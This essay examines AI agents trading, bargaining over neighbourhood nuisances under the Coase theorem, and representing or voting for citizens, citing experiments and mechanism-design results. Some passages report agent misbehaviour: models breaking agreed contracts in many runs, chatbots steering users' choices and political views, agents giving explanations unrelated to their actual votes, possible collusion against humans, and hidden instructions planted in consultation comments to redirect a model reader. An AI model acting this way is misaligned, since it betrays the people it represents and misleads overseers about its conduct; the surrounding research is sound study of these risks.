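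Using models from several providers doesn't guarantee that their mistakes will be independent. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of open-ended questions, found that models from different companies often give strikingly similar answers. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft built a simulated market in which customers' agents request things such as meals and businesses' agents reply with proposals. The best models came close to the ideal result when the search function found the right businesses, but did much worse as the market grew. All of the models tended to accept the first proposal they received, so a fast response was 10 to 30 times as valuable as a good offer.

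If agents tend to accept the first proposal they receive, businesses will compete on speed instead of price or quality. The market can prevent this by collecting proposals until a deadline, then showing them together, in a different random order to each agent. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) proposed a similar change for stock exchanges, where traders spend heavily to be milliseconds faster. Agents that favour whatever is at the top of a list will still make mistakes, but because each agent sees a different order, the mistakes will no longer push prices in one direction.

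Feedback between agents can do more damage than any single error. Baronchelli recounts how in 2011 two Amazon booksellers' programs priced an out-of-print biology book, *The Making of a Fly*, at $23,698,655.93. Michael Eisen, a biologist who watched the price climb, worked out that one program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round therefore raised both prices by roughly 27%, enough to take a $100 book past $23 million in 52 rounds.

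Nobody bought the book, so no one lost money, but an agent told to buy it at any price could have bought it. Stock exchanges pause trading when a price moves too far in a few minutes, and a shop could likewise suspend an automated price that doubles within a day until a person has looked at it. Providers can limit shared mistakes by introducing updates gradually. If a provider with a million users first releases an update to 1% of them, a new flaw affects 10,000 people, and the provider has a chance to notice it before the update reaches everyone else.

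### Who builds and runs the market

Agents might develop good trading rules by themselves. In *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?*, Imas and a co-author tested this on money, one of the oldest market institutions. Each agent owned one good and wanted another. Barter works only if the agent that has what you want also wants what you have. With 12 agents, the chance that a given owner wants your good is about one in eleven, so most trades have to pass through several agents.

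The agents traded successfully in very small groups, but in groups of 8 to 12, fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. A central planner helped only slightly, and letting the agents issue IOUs didn't help much either. The agents could explain in conversation that IOUs ought to circulate as money, but they never used them that way. When the researchers added an exchange with money and prices, every agent got what it wanted.

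The experiment doesn't quite prove that agents need money, because the exchange changed how agents traded as well as what they paid with, and its prices stayed fixed. If a full set of swaps existed, a short conventional program could have found it, so the planner probably failed because of the language model that did the planning. Hospitals use such programs to arrange chains of kidney donations between strangers without payment. The experiment better supports Imas's broader conclusion that capable agents don't automatically create the institutions they need, and somebody has to build them.

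The owner of a closed platform could set the rules for markets in which agents trade. Rothschild, in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, a reply to Shahidi and colleagues, draws on earlier work with co-authors to compare two futures. In an open "web of agents", anyone's agent could talk to any business's agent. In "walled gardens", large platforms would decide which agents may talk to each other. Platforms have power partly because explaining your needs to a new company is tedious. Agents could remove that obstacle, but platforms can recreate it by restricting communication, and would then keep most of the gains.

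Rothschild expects consumers to have their own agents that deal directly with businesses' agents, because software that imitates a person clicking through a website is unreliable and provokes resistance. He acknowledges that walled gardens are the status quo, since they reduce risk for everyone. The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity suggests that large platforms will not open up voluntarily. Open markets for agents therefore probably depend on access laws such as Warner's bill, and may appear first among businesses too small to keep customers in a walled garden.

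Application fees, caps on applications, deadlines for offers and pauses in trading all need an operator that can exclude anyone who breaks the rules. A closed platform can do this, but it can also charge outside agents a high fee and exempt its own. On an open web nobody can enforce a cap, because an agent that has used its five applications in one place can send more through another. Baronchelli fears that a few platforms will probably govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. He would prefer to divide powers among institutions, as financial markets do. A platform could then set a fee for sending offers, but it would have to charge its own agents the same, and an agent it excluded could appeal to an independent body.

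## Using agents to bargain over shared problems

Even a fair deal between two agents can harm people who have no part in it. If a shop's agent and a customer's agent agree on a cheap delivery at five in the morning, the lorry wakes the customer's neighbours. Governments usually deal with such externalities through bans, permits or taxes. Agents might instead let the neighbours and the delivery company settle the matter themselves.

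### Coase's argument

The idea goes back to Coase, who had earlier argued that firms exist because using markets is costly. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), he considered a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighbour's farm and destroy crops. In his example, the first animal destroys $1 worth of crops, the second another $2 and the third another $3.

Suppose the third animal would earn the cattle-raiser $2.50 but cause the farmer $3 of damage. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for the damage, he won't keep the animal. If he doesn't have to pay, the farmer can offer him $2.75 to do without it, and both gain. If the animal would earn him $5, he keeps it under either rule. The herd ends up the same size, and the law determines only who pays whom.

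This result is now called the Coase theorem. If rights are clear and there are no transaction costs, the parties will bargain to the efficient outcome, the one with the largest combined gain, no matter who holds the right at the start. Coase thought that bargaining usually did involve transaction costs. But the theorem suggests that if those costs were much lower, bargaining could replace some regulation.

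*The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025) points out that "transaction cost" is hard to define precisely. If the term covers everything that can stop a good deal, the theorem is true by definition, and nobody can use it to predict what agents will achieve. If it covers only the time and money that people spend on finding each other, haggling and enforcing terms, agents can clearly reduce both, but other obstacles may remain.

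### A proposal and a programme to build it

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier argues that personal agents could make such bargaining practical for millions of people. (Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity.) In his main example, a resident's agent knows that her child has asthma, so it asks a high price for letting diesel lorries into her street. A lorry's agent compares that price with the cost of a detour. If a neighbour in labour needs the fastest route to hospital, the other agents drop their prices to clear the way, whereas a ban would treat all of these trips alike.

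Krier would handle noise and planning similarly. An agent might know that its user tolerates loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays. A developer who wanted to put up an ugly building would have to find out how much money it would take to get every homeowner to agree, and would build only if the site was worth more than that to him.

The state keeps several jobs in this scheme. It defines property rights and runs the courts that make the lorry's owner pay. Elected bodies decide who starts with each right, and some community questions are decided by equal vote instead of a market. The state also forbids dangers that nobody should be able to buy permission for, such as engineered pathogens. Krier concedes that the state is hard to bargain with, because it can break its promises and no higher court can make it keep them. He hopes that public records of every deal would make breaking a promise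 politically damaging.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, is paying for some of the necessary technology. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) uses Krier's lorry example to point out that nobody drafts a contract over £0.02 of pollution, so streets end up either closed to vehicles or open to all of them. The programme has nearly £50 million to fund basic research and open-source tools that turn a user's vague wishes into precise rules, negotiate, choose a secure way to carry out the deal, and prove to the user what happened.

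ARIA will test agents in an "Arena", a physical site in Britain where they run small businesses, operate machines and sell real products. Other teams will earn rewards for finding weaknesses. According to its *Scaling Trust* funding page, the agency first planned to open the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects to open it in early 2027.

ARIA leaves it to industry to make agents intelligent and faithful to their users, and believes that work on coordination can advance even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents. That is plausible for secure communication but less so for disputes between neighbours, because an agent that misjudges how much its user hates noise will make a bad deal even if the channel is secure.

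### What neighbours keep to themselves

Even when bargaining is easy, people may lie about what a deal is worth to them. Suppose a drummer has the right to practise in the evening, and the man next door would like to buy an hour of quiet. The hour is worth somewhere between £0 and £100 to each of them, with every amount equally likely, and neither knows the other's figure. If drumming is worth £40 to the drummer and quiet is worth £60 to the neighbour, both would gain from a deal at £50. But the drummer has a reason to exaggerate his figure, and the neighbour has a reason to understate his.

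Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure fully overcomes this. Their theorem applies to one buyer and one seller who each know only their own value, when the two values are independent and can fall anywhere in ranges that overlap. If both sides act in their own interest, neither expects to lose by taking part, and no outsider adds money, no procedure can produce a deal every time the buyer's value is higher than the seller's. The proof doesn't depend on how long bargaining takes or what it costs, so the result also applies to faster agents.

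In the drummer's case, let *d* be the value of quiet minus the value of drumming, in units of £100. When *d* is positive, its probability density is 1 − *d*. If both values were public, the average gain would be

∫₀¹ *d*(1 − *d*) d*d* = 1/6

Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the best achievable procedure produces a deal only if the values differ by at least a quarter of the range. That reduces the average gain to

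∫ from 1/4 to 1 of *d*(1 − *d*) d*d* = 9/64

which is about 84% of 1/6. One simple procedure achieves this. Both sides name a price at the same moment, and if the buyer's is higher they trade at the average. The drummer who values his hour at £40 then does best to ask for £51.67, and the neighbour who values quiet at £60 does best to offer £48.33. The deal fails, although both would have gained from it.

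| Way of settling | When they make a deal | Share of worthwhile deals made | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both values public | Quiet is worth more than drumming | 100% | £16.67 |
| Best achievable bargaining | Quiet is worth at least £25 more | 56% | £14.06 |
| Fixed price of £50 | Quiet is worth over £50, drumming under £50 | 50% | £12.50 |

The loss is modest because the deals that fail are the least valuable ones. Even the best possible haggling adds only £1.56 to what a posted price of £50 achieves. If agents help these two, it will be mainly by making it easy to offer any price at all, which few people would do with a neighbour in person.

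Splitting the right can do better than either. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer showed in 1987 that two people who each own half of something can reach the efficient outcome even if neither knows how much the other values it. Suppose the drummer and his neighbour each control half of the hour. Both report what the full hour is worth to them, and whoever reports the higher value gets the whole hour and pays the other a third of that value. Each does best by reporting honestly if the other does too, because neither knows whether he will end up buying or selling. Lawmakers could therefore choose starting rights partly to make later bargaining easier.

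Bargaining also conveys less information when it takes little effort, and the same is true of job applications, as one reader of Krier's essay pointed out on the Cosmos Institute site. A resident who gives up an evening to oppose a planning application shows the council that she cares, but the council learns much less from forty objections that agents file without any effort from residents.

### Forty households and one party

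With many parties, the losses become substantial. Suppose a host has the right to hold a late-night event worth £900 to him. Each of 40 households would lose £30 worth of sleep and peace, or £1,200 in total, so the event should not go ahead. If every household contributed £22.50, they could pay the host £900 to cancel, and each would be £7.50 better off.

But a household that refuses to contribute saves £22.50 and probably still gets its quiet night, because the other 39 can buy it for £23.08 each. All 40 households have the same reason to refuse, and if enough of them *free ride* in this way, the event goes ahead.

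Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that economists had overlooked this step by assuming that everybody affected was already taking part in the bargaining. In a voluntary system, people first decide whether to take part. In the example, a deal leaves the contributors better off only if at least 31 households join. If exactly 31 join, each pays £29.03 and gains 97p, and none wants to leave because the deal would collapse. The efficient outcome is therefore possible, but not if taking part uses even £1 worth of each household's attention. Dixit and Olson find the same fragility in their own model.

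It is also unclear which 31 households should join. If each of the 40 joins at random with the same probability, the only stable probability above zero is about 10%. At that rate, the chance that 31 join is almost zero.

Hong and Lim (2016) ran the two-stage game with human players. The outcomes fell short of full efficiency, but by less than Dixit and Olson predicted, especially in larger groups. People may contribute because they feel they should, but an agent whose user has told it to save money might not contribute, so delegation could make free riding worse.

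People can also gain by waiting when neighbours build something together. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) studies facilities whose owners can exclude others, such as a battery shared by one street. It gives examples in which rights are clear and bargaining is free, yet the outcome is inefficient because some people stay out at first and negotiate access later.

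*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) applies similar reasoning to jobs. A firm that automates work imposes part of the cost on other firms, because workers who lose their jobs buy less from everybody. An agent that bargains for a worker with her own employer can't address that cost, and a pact among all firms would fail because each gains by leaving it. The paper concludes that incentives are the obstacle and would remain so even if negotiating were free.

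### When everybody must agree

Suppose instead that the households have a right to quiet, so the host needs all 40 to consent. The £900 event doesn't happen, which is the right result, and nobody has to bargain. But an event worth £1,500 should go ahead, because the host could pay each household £30 and keep £300. Once 39 have signed for £30 each, the last one can demand up to £330. If several households *hold out* like this, the deal fails.

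Private information makes agreement harder. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved under mild conditions that when everybody must agree and people's values are private and independent, the probability of reaching an efficient agreement falls towards zero as the group grows. Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, points out that people's values are often related. If scientists discover that a gas is harmful, everybody's estimate of the damage rises, so a mediator can check each person's report against the others. In his model, large groups can then reach the efficient result. But one of the schemes he uses to prove this compensates badly affected people only if everybody reports being badly affected. With 40 households that would almost never happen, so few victims would accept the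 scheme.

Krier proposes that neighbours form a bargaining club. Each member privately enters the lowest payment she would accept, and software turns the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer with the same payment for all. He argues that members then do best to answer honestly, because exaggerating risks losing the deal without increasing their own payment.

If everybody must agree and all households receive the same payment, that payment has to match the highest amount any household asks for. Suppose a host's event would cost 39 households £30 each and one household with a newborn £60. The host must pay all 40 households £60, or £2,400 in total, although their combined loss is only £1,230. An event worth £1,500 to the host therefore fails even if everybody is honest. If the event is worth £3,000, the household with the newborn could raise its own payment to £75 by exaggerating its loss.

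Krier's other remedy is an "option fee", a regular charge on whatever price a person claims. At 5% a year, a homeowner who demands £200,000 to accept a building that blocks her view pays £10,000 a year. The fee discourages bluffing, but she pays just as much if the view really is worth £200,000 to her.

A court or council could avoid hold-outs by setting the price itself, an approach Calabresi and Melamed analysed in 1972. If the host may go ahead whenever he pays £30 to each household, the £900 event doesn't happen and the £1,500 event does, with no negotiation. The household with the newborn would receive £30 less than its loss. Someone also has to estimate the typical loss, and residents' agents could help with that.

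Hold-outs lose their power if the buyer can choose among sellers. Suppose 40 heat pumps overload the cable under a street on cold evenings, and the network company needs any ten of them to pause for an hour. Each household's agent states the least it would accept for pausing. The ten cheapest pause, and each receives the price asked by the eleventh-cheapest. No agent can gain by exaggerating, because its own figure never sets its payment. Free riding isn't a problem because the company is the only payer, and meters show who paused. This seems a better place for agents to start than a planning dispute, in which every homeowner has a veto.

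### Starting rights, threats and missing people

Under the theorem, every starting point leads to an efficient outcome, but not always the same one. Suppose a night delivery is worth £20 to a haulier. A poor resident can afford to pay only £5 for quiet, but if she already had the right to it, she wouldn't sell it for less than £50. The lorry therefore comes if the haulier starts with the right, but not if the resident does. Krier accepts this and calls the initial allocation of rights a constitutional choice. He would begin with existing law and let democratic institutions change it. But many everyday nuisances have no clear legal owner, and agents would force lawmakers to decide thousands of such cases.

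Paying people to stop doing harm also encourages threats. Suppose a promoter announces a street event that would lose him £200 if he held it, hoping residents will pay him £900 to cancel. Each permit costs £50. If one street in ten pays, and he cancels the other events anyway, he makes an average of £40 per street. That is barely worth a person's effort, but an agent can repeat the scheme on a thousand streets.

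Something similar happened under a United Nations scheme that gave refrigerant factories carbon credits for destroying a potent greenhouse gas they produced as waste. Some factories appear to have produced more of the gas to earn credits, and the European Union banned the credits from 2013. Giving residents the right to quiet removes the promoter's opportunity, but it brings back the hold-out problem. Paying only for reductions in an established activity also helps, though a household could run its heat pump harder beforehand to be paid for turning it down.

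People without agents can end up worse off than before the system existed. If the residents of two streets charge lorries £5 and those of a third have no agents to charge for them, the lorries will all take the third street. Krier suggests public vouchers for basic agents. These would be least generous for minor matters such as parking disputes, so it matters a great deal to people on the third street whether the vouchers cover bargaining over traffic. Even if everyone had equally good agents, richer streets could still charge more, and the lorries would go where people need money most.

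People who aren't born yet can't instruct an agent. Suppose a factory's waste will cause £1 million of damage in 100 years. £52,000 invested today at 3% a year would grow to cover it, so a trustee for future residents could in principle sell the right to pollute for that amount. But the bargain protects those residents only if nobody spends the fund for a century and the trustee has correctly guessed what they would have wanted. A legal limit is safer where the damage is irreversible.

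### What people refuse to sell

Even people with capable agents may not want to bargain. In 1993 Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss community whether they would accept a nuclear waste site nearby. About half said yes. When the researchers added an offer of compensation, support fell to about a quarter. The offer seems to have led residents to see accepting the site as an unattractive commercial deal rather than a civic duty.

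Prices can also weaken courtesy. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied Israeli nurseries that began to fine parents who collected their children late. Lateness increased, and it stayed high after the nurseries dropped the fine. An agent that charges the neighbours for every noisy evening might likewise lead them to pay for noise instead of trying to avoid it. Another of Krier's readers objected that much of this world is already possible and that people "*hate* it". Krier would settle some questions by equal votes instead of through the market, but somebody would still have to decide which questions.

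### Promises that software can keep

The best reply to the many-party problem is that agents, unlike people, could bind themselves not to renegotiate. Suppose each of the 40 households promises to pay £22.50 if all the others do, and nothing otherwise. Refusing no longer brings a free quiet night, so each household gains £7.50 by joining. Among people the promise isn't credible, because if one household refuses, the other 39 still gain by paying the host, and everybody knows that they will probably do so.

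Tennenholtz showed in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) how readable source code can support such promises. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each side gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Suppose each player submits a program that can read the other's code. One possible program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, they get 3 each. A player who switches to anything else gets at most 1, so neither wants to switch.

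This program is brittle, because a single extra space in the other program's code makes it defect. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) studied programs that instead look for a mathematical proof of what the other will do. Two programs that defect unless they can prove that the other cooperates end up cooperating, provided they can search for long enough. Two programs that cooperate unless they can prove that the other defects end up defecting, so a designer who chose them because they sound friendlier would be choosing the wrong program. In both cases, finding a proof of the outcome would bring that outcome about, and Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that such a proof exists.

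ARIA lists readable code and verifiable commitments among the advantages agents have over people. But reading a language model's parameters doesn't reveal what it will do, so the commitment has to be written into a small conventional program that controls the money. Secure hardware can then prove to the other side which program is running. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark for language models in social dilemmas, includes a related device called a *mediator*. Players may let the mediator move for them, and its action depends on how many do so. For example, it can cooperate if everyone delegates and defect otherwise.

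Even when promises are binding, households still have private information. If each household has a 5% chance of being away that weekend and so not caring, the chance that all 40 will sign is only 13% (0.95⁴⁰). A contract that needs 35 signatures is more likely to succeed, but it again tempts households to free-ride.

Confidential computation lets people share facts they would otherwise hide. Two agents can enter their principals' figures into a protected program that reveals only whether there is a deal and at what price, then erases the rest. But the program can't tell whether a figure is true. The theorem still applies unless the agents replace claims with evidence, such as ticket sales that show what an event is worth or a medical record that shows a child has asthma.

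These tools also help people who use threats to get money. A promoter's threat to hold an event unless residents pay is far more convincing if his program is bound to carry it out. If half of all streets then pay £900, and he loses £200 on each of the others, he averages £300 per street after paying for the permit, instead of £40. ARIA itself warns that agents with cryptographic skills might collude against humans.

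### What experiments have shown

No published trial has yet used agents to settle a real dispute among many neighbours. The nearest evidence comes from simulated contracts, and it suggests that carrying out an agreement will be as hard as reaching one. Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, had language models negotiate a catering supply contract and then carry it out over several weeks, with random prices, spoilage and delivery losses. When there was little uncertainty, the models agreed on good contracts. In one highly uncertain setting, only three of nine pairings of models reached contracts that benefited both sides. The models also failed to add clauses for things that might go wrong unless they were prompted to.

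The agents then broke their contracts in 16% to 90% of runs, depending on the model and setting, even when the terms were easy to meet. Telling them not to, or giving them institutional incentives to comply, reduced the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%, though their profits fell. This supports Krier's view that agents' bargains need a state or some other enforcer. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) points out that an enforcer also has to know what the agents agreed, so its benchmark has agents negotiate their own contracts, in forms ranging from plain language to computer code.

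Private information hindered bargaining less in Liang and Xu's supply-chain experiment. Although only the buyer knew the likely demand, agents agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the possible gains, before subtracting losses from delay. But a supplier and a buyer can reasonably expect that some contract will suit both, whereas a drummer and his neighbour often have nothing to gain from a deal.

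ARIA has also funded a small pilot by Samuele Marro and his team. In an ARIA interview, *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Marro reports that two agents that don't trust each other can negotiate a contract and turn it into a blockchain program that enforces it. Such a program can withhold a payment, but it can't detect whether the drummer has stopped unless somebody supplies a trustworthy microphone. Marro now wants to try 10, 100 or 1,000 agents. Free riding and hold-outs become much harder to avoid in groups of that size.

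## Letting agents speak or vote for citizens

Krier would settle some community questions by equal vote instead of by bargaining. But voting takes time too, and a resident without time to bargain over lorries probably doesn't have time to read a planning proposal either. An agent that knows her views could fill in the ballot for her. Whether an agent should do this depends partly on what people expect of a political representative.

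### What a representative has to do

Hanna Pitkin, whose 1967 book still frames the debate, defined representing people as making them "present again". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, she distinguished several views of what this involves. One concerns the formal arrangements that determine how representatives get their position (authorisation) and whether the people they represent can question or punish them (accountability). Others concern whether representatives resemble those people, act in their interest or have their acceptance.

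An AI agent can have clearer authorisation from a citizen than an elected representative does. A mandate can record exactly what the citizen has delegated to the agent, whereas a voter whose candidate lost is represented by someone she voted against.

Holding an agent accountable is harder. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes punishing a representative from having her explain what she did and why. A citizen can dismiss her agent, but the agent loses nothing and its provider loses only one customer. The agent can explain its vote at any length, but the explanation may have little to do with what caused the vote. *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'* (Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça, 2026) argues that people should define and record agents' goals so that responsibility can be traced to a person, but this helps only if the agent pursues the recorded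 goal.

Resemblance, or how often an agent chooses what its user would have chosen, is the easiest standard to measure, and most experiments measure it. Acting in the user's interest demands more. A woman who has opposed every cycle lane may change her mind when her daughter starts cycling to school, but an agent that relies on her old answers would still vote against a new one.

### Informing a citizen and drafting her submission

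The most modest option is for an agent to tell a citizen that a vote is coming and explain what is at stake. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, a website that compares users' answers with party positions, has done part of this since 2002. An agent could do both for every local consultation.

The main risk is that agents will steer the citizens they represent. In the book experiment described earlier, a chatbot told to persuade people nearly tripled the share who chose a sponsored book. Political views are harder to shift. In an experiment that Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, a conversation with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, which could still be enough to decide a close election.

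An agent can also draft a citizen's submission to a consultation, which mainly helps people who find official forms difficult. AI also helps campaigners. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (David Altman, 2026) describes political players and advocacy groups that use it to draft ballot initiatives, gather signatures and persuade voters.

Fake comments were a problem in public consultations before language models came into wide use. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, and that one college student had submitted 7.7 million of them. Much of the text was repetitive, which made the fakes easier to spot, but a language model can write each comment differently.

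Suppose a council receives 2,000 comments on a new power line. An official who spends ten minutes on each will need about 330 hours to read them. If agents raise the number to 200,000, the reading would take one official about 19 years of full-time work. The council will then have a model read the comments, and somebody can hide instructions to that model in one of them. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) simulated such attacks with data from a British deliberation experiment. The attacks aimed to amplify some views, suppress others or redirect the consensus, and their success varied with the balance of opinion and the rhetoric used.

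The best defence against mass submissions written by agents is probably to stop using one consultation for two purposes. A council wants to learn facts and arguments that its officials missed, and it needs to read a good argument only once. It also wants to know how many residents object. The number of submissions never measured this well, because people with strong views are more likely to write. A survey of randomly chosen residents measures it better. If the council announces that it will not count submissions, campaigners have less reason to send thousands. Proof of personhood would limit submissions under fake names, but not those from real people whose agents write about everything.

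### Speaking for her in a deliberation

Deliberation is meant to let people change their views as well as state them. The political scientist James Fishkin argues that it is hard to have mass participation, equal influence and careful discussion together. Elections allow mass participation without careful discussion, and citizens' assemblies do the reverse.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tried to ease this conflict with an AI mediator, the Habermas Machine. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* explains how it works:

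1. Each member of a small group writes a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines these rankings.
4. Members rank the leading drafts themselves and write critiques of the winner.
5. The system drafts revised statements, and members vote again.

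The study's 5,734 participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. The simulated election in step 3 contributed most to the statements' popularity. The machine initially gave minority views roughly proportional weight, but gave them too much after the critiques. Its predictions only determine which drafts people see, so participants whose views it predicts wrongly can still vote against the result.

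A single statement may hide disagreement. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) looked for a set of statements that represents a population proportionally. With 100 people and five statements, any 20 people who share a view have a claim to one of the five. More exactly, a set fails if at least 20 people would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level, while each rates their assigned statement below that level. Fish and colleagues proved that their procedure never produces a failing set if a model can predict people's ratings perfectly and write the best statement for any group.

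Real models can't do this, so the researchers tested the procedure on abortion policy. They used the views of 100 Americans to produce five statements, then assigned each statement to 20 people from a new sample of 100. Of those 100 people, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and 78 said the same of statements that GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt, so the procedure added little on this familiar topic. The procedure's larger benefit may be that people can check the result. Fish and colleagues suggest letting participants vote on one another's statements too, and rejecting the model's set if a large enough group prefers something else. A 2025 sequel, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, reports that GPT-4o struggled to identify groups with similar opinions, so the researchers gave it groups already formed by other means.

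In all of these systems, people write their own opinions. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website of the same name where agents write opinions for their users. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes on her views, and joins discussions while she is away. It also ranks possible group statements and may propose one. By May 2026, 159 agents had submitted 2,404 opinions in 140 deliberations.

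The agents' opinions were suspiciously similar. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed its user on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive, and opinions from agents that users ran on other services were just as similar. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but it suggests that agents fill gaps in their notes with the model's default opinions.

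Users could correct anything their agent wrote, and a weekly email showed them the action most likely to misrepresent them. Only 8 of 91 users revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but many probably never checked. A correction changes only what the agent writes in future, so the more an agent has done, the more old mistakes users have to find and fix themselves.

### Predicting her vote

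In 2018 César Hidalgo, who studies collective learning, proposed *augmented democracy*, in which each citizen trains a software agent that can represent her on individual policies. Elections make voters choose between bundles of policies, so somebody who likes one candidate's tax plan and the other's health plan can't vote for both. Few people have time to vote on hundreds of separate proposals themselves, but Hidalgo's agents could do it for them.

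*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) tested the idea using 67 proposals from Lula's and Bolsonaro's programmes for Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a website, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of these proposals. The researchers trained six language models on data from half of the volunteers, then tested how well the models predicted the other half's choices from facts such as their age, education, location and political orientation.

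The best model was right 77% of the time about which of two proposals a volunteer would choose, and three others were right about 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models were usually more accurate than a rule that people always prefer their own candidate's proposals. When left-wing volunteers chose between a proposal of Lula's and one he had not made, that rule was right in 71% of cases and every model in at least 80%. But all six models predicted liberals' choices better than conservatives', and graduates' better than non-graduates'. Some predictions changed when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals.

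These agents had little information about any individual, so two women of the same age, education, city and politics would get the same vote. The method worked better for estimating what the whole group wanted. The preferences of a random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, explained about 30% of the variation in how popular the proposals were among all 267. Adding a model's predictions for other volunteers raised this to about 75%. That is useful for a survey, but it doesn't show that an agent would vote as the person it represents wants.

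In *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) gave agents more personal information. In an earlier experiment, 180 students in Zurich had chosen among 24 city projects, such as cycling and cultural schemes. The researchers gave GPT-4 a description of each student's district and interests and had it vote in the student's place. The agents' overall ranking agreed with the students' on about 77% of pairs of projects. But an individual agent that picked five projects typically matched only two of its student's five.

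The agents also gave more support than the students did to their own districts and favourite kinds of project. Reversing the project numbers changed the overall result noticeably, although each agent gave a convincing reason for its vote. An agent's explanation is therefore poor evidence of why it voted that way. Both experiments used models that are now old. Newer ones probably follow descriptions better, but they would still lack any information the user left out.

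### Casting her vote

The clearest examples of agents that cast votes come from decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online organisations whose members vote with tokens, much as shareholders vote with shares. Such agents are still rare. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) examined descriptions of 750 projects that combine AI agents with blockchains and found 10 in which agents take part in governance.

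In September 2024 the DAO that governs Arbitrum, a blockchain network, lent the votes of 7 million tokens to a company, Event Horizon, for a year. People who held a few hundred dollars' worth of tokens rarely voted because they had no influence, so the company planned to let them share the borrowed votes. But for six months only 10 to 15 people voted on a typical proposal. Users told the company that following the debates took too much time.

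Event Horizon then offered agents that learned a user's preferences from a few questions in under two minutes. Within two weeks it had 150 voters, each with about 43,000 tokens' worth of votes. The company argued that 10,000 agents that were 90% accurate would be better than ten people, and saw "no meaningful distinction" in who casts the vote. It published no test of whether its agents were 90% accurate.

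According to the company's figures, each new user controlled votes worth over $20,000, so fake accounts were valuable. After an incident with fake identities, the company tightened its checks and promised to abstain whenever its votes would decide a contentious proposal. That made the experiment safer, but it also denied users a say when their votes would have mattered most.

In May 2025 L2BEAT's *Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* pointed out that the DAO had approved a plan to involve more people but had never approved agents. L2BEAT, a research group that also votes on behalf of other token holders, offered three options: keep the 7 million votes, cut them to 100,000 or end the scheme. The cut won with Event Horizon's support, and the proposal's discussion thread records the return of 6.9 million tokens. Voters in the thread complained that the company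 had drifted from its mandate and that nobody had set clear targets. In Pitkin's terms, the agents had authorisation from their users but not from the members who lent the votes.

One delegate wanted to keep all 7 million votes active for a different reason. The DAO was struggling to reach its quorum, the minimum turnout for a valid vote. A quorum is supposed to show that enough people care about a proposal, but agents that vote on everything can easily reach one even when hardly anybody has noticed the proposal.

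House of Stake, the governance body of the NEAR blockchain, is developing "verifiable AI delegates" to increase participation, according to its *Stanford OpenLab Research Partnership*. *DAO-AI* (2025) simulated an agent's votes on past proposals and found that they matched the final outcome about 93% of the time. An agent that always voted yes would score 90% if nine in ten proposals passed, so the result may reflect little skill. It also measures agreement with the winning side, so it doesn't show how well an agent would represent a user in the minority.

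### When the agents share a model

Condorcet showed in 1785 why large groups can make better decisions than their members. Suppose 1,001 people vote on a question with a right answer, such as which of two flood defences will hold. Each is right 55% of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that the majority is right is the chance that at least 501 of them are:

∑ from *k* = 501 to 1,001 of C(1,001, *k*) × 0.55^*k* × 0.45^(1,001 − *k*) ≈ 99.9%

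Here C(1,001, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* voters are right. The majority's accuracy starts to fall long before everybody delegates to agents that share one model's errors. If all 1,001 voters do, they are right or wrong together, and the majority is right only 55% of the time.

| Voters whose agents share one model's errors | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 99.9% |
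| 50 | 97% |
| 100 | 72% |
| 200 | 55% |
| All 1,001 | 55% |

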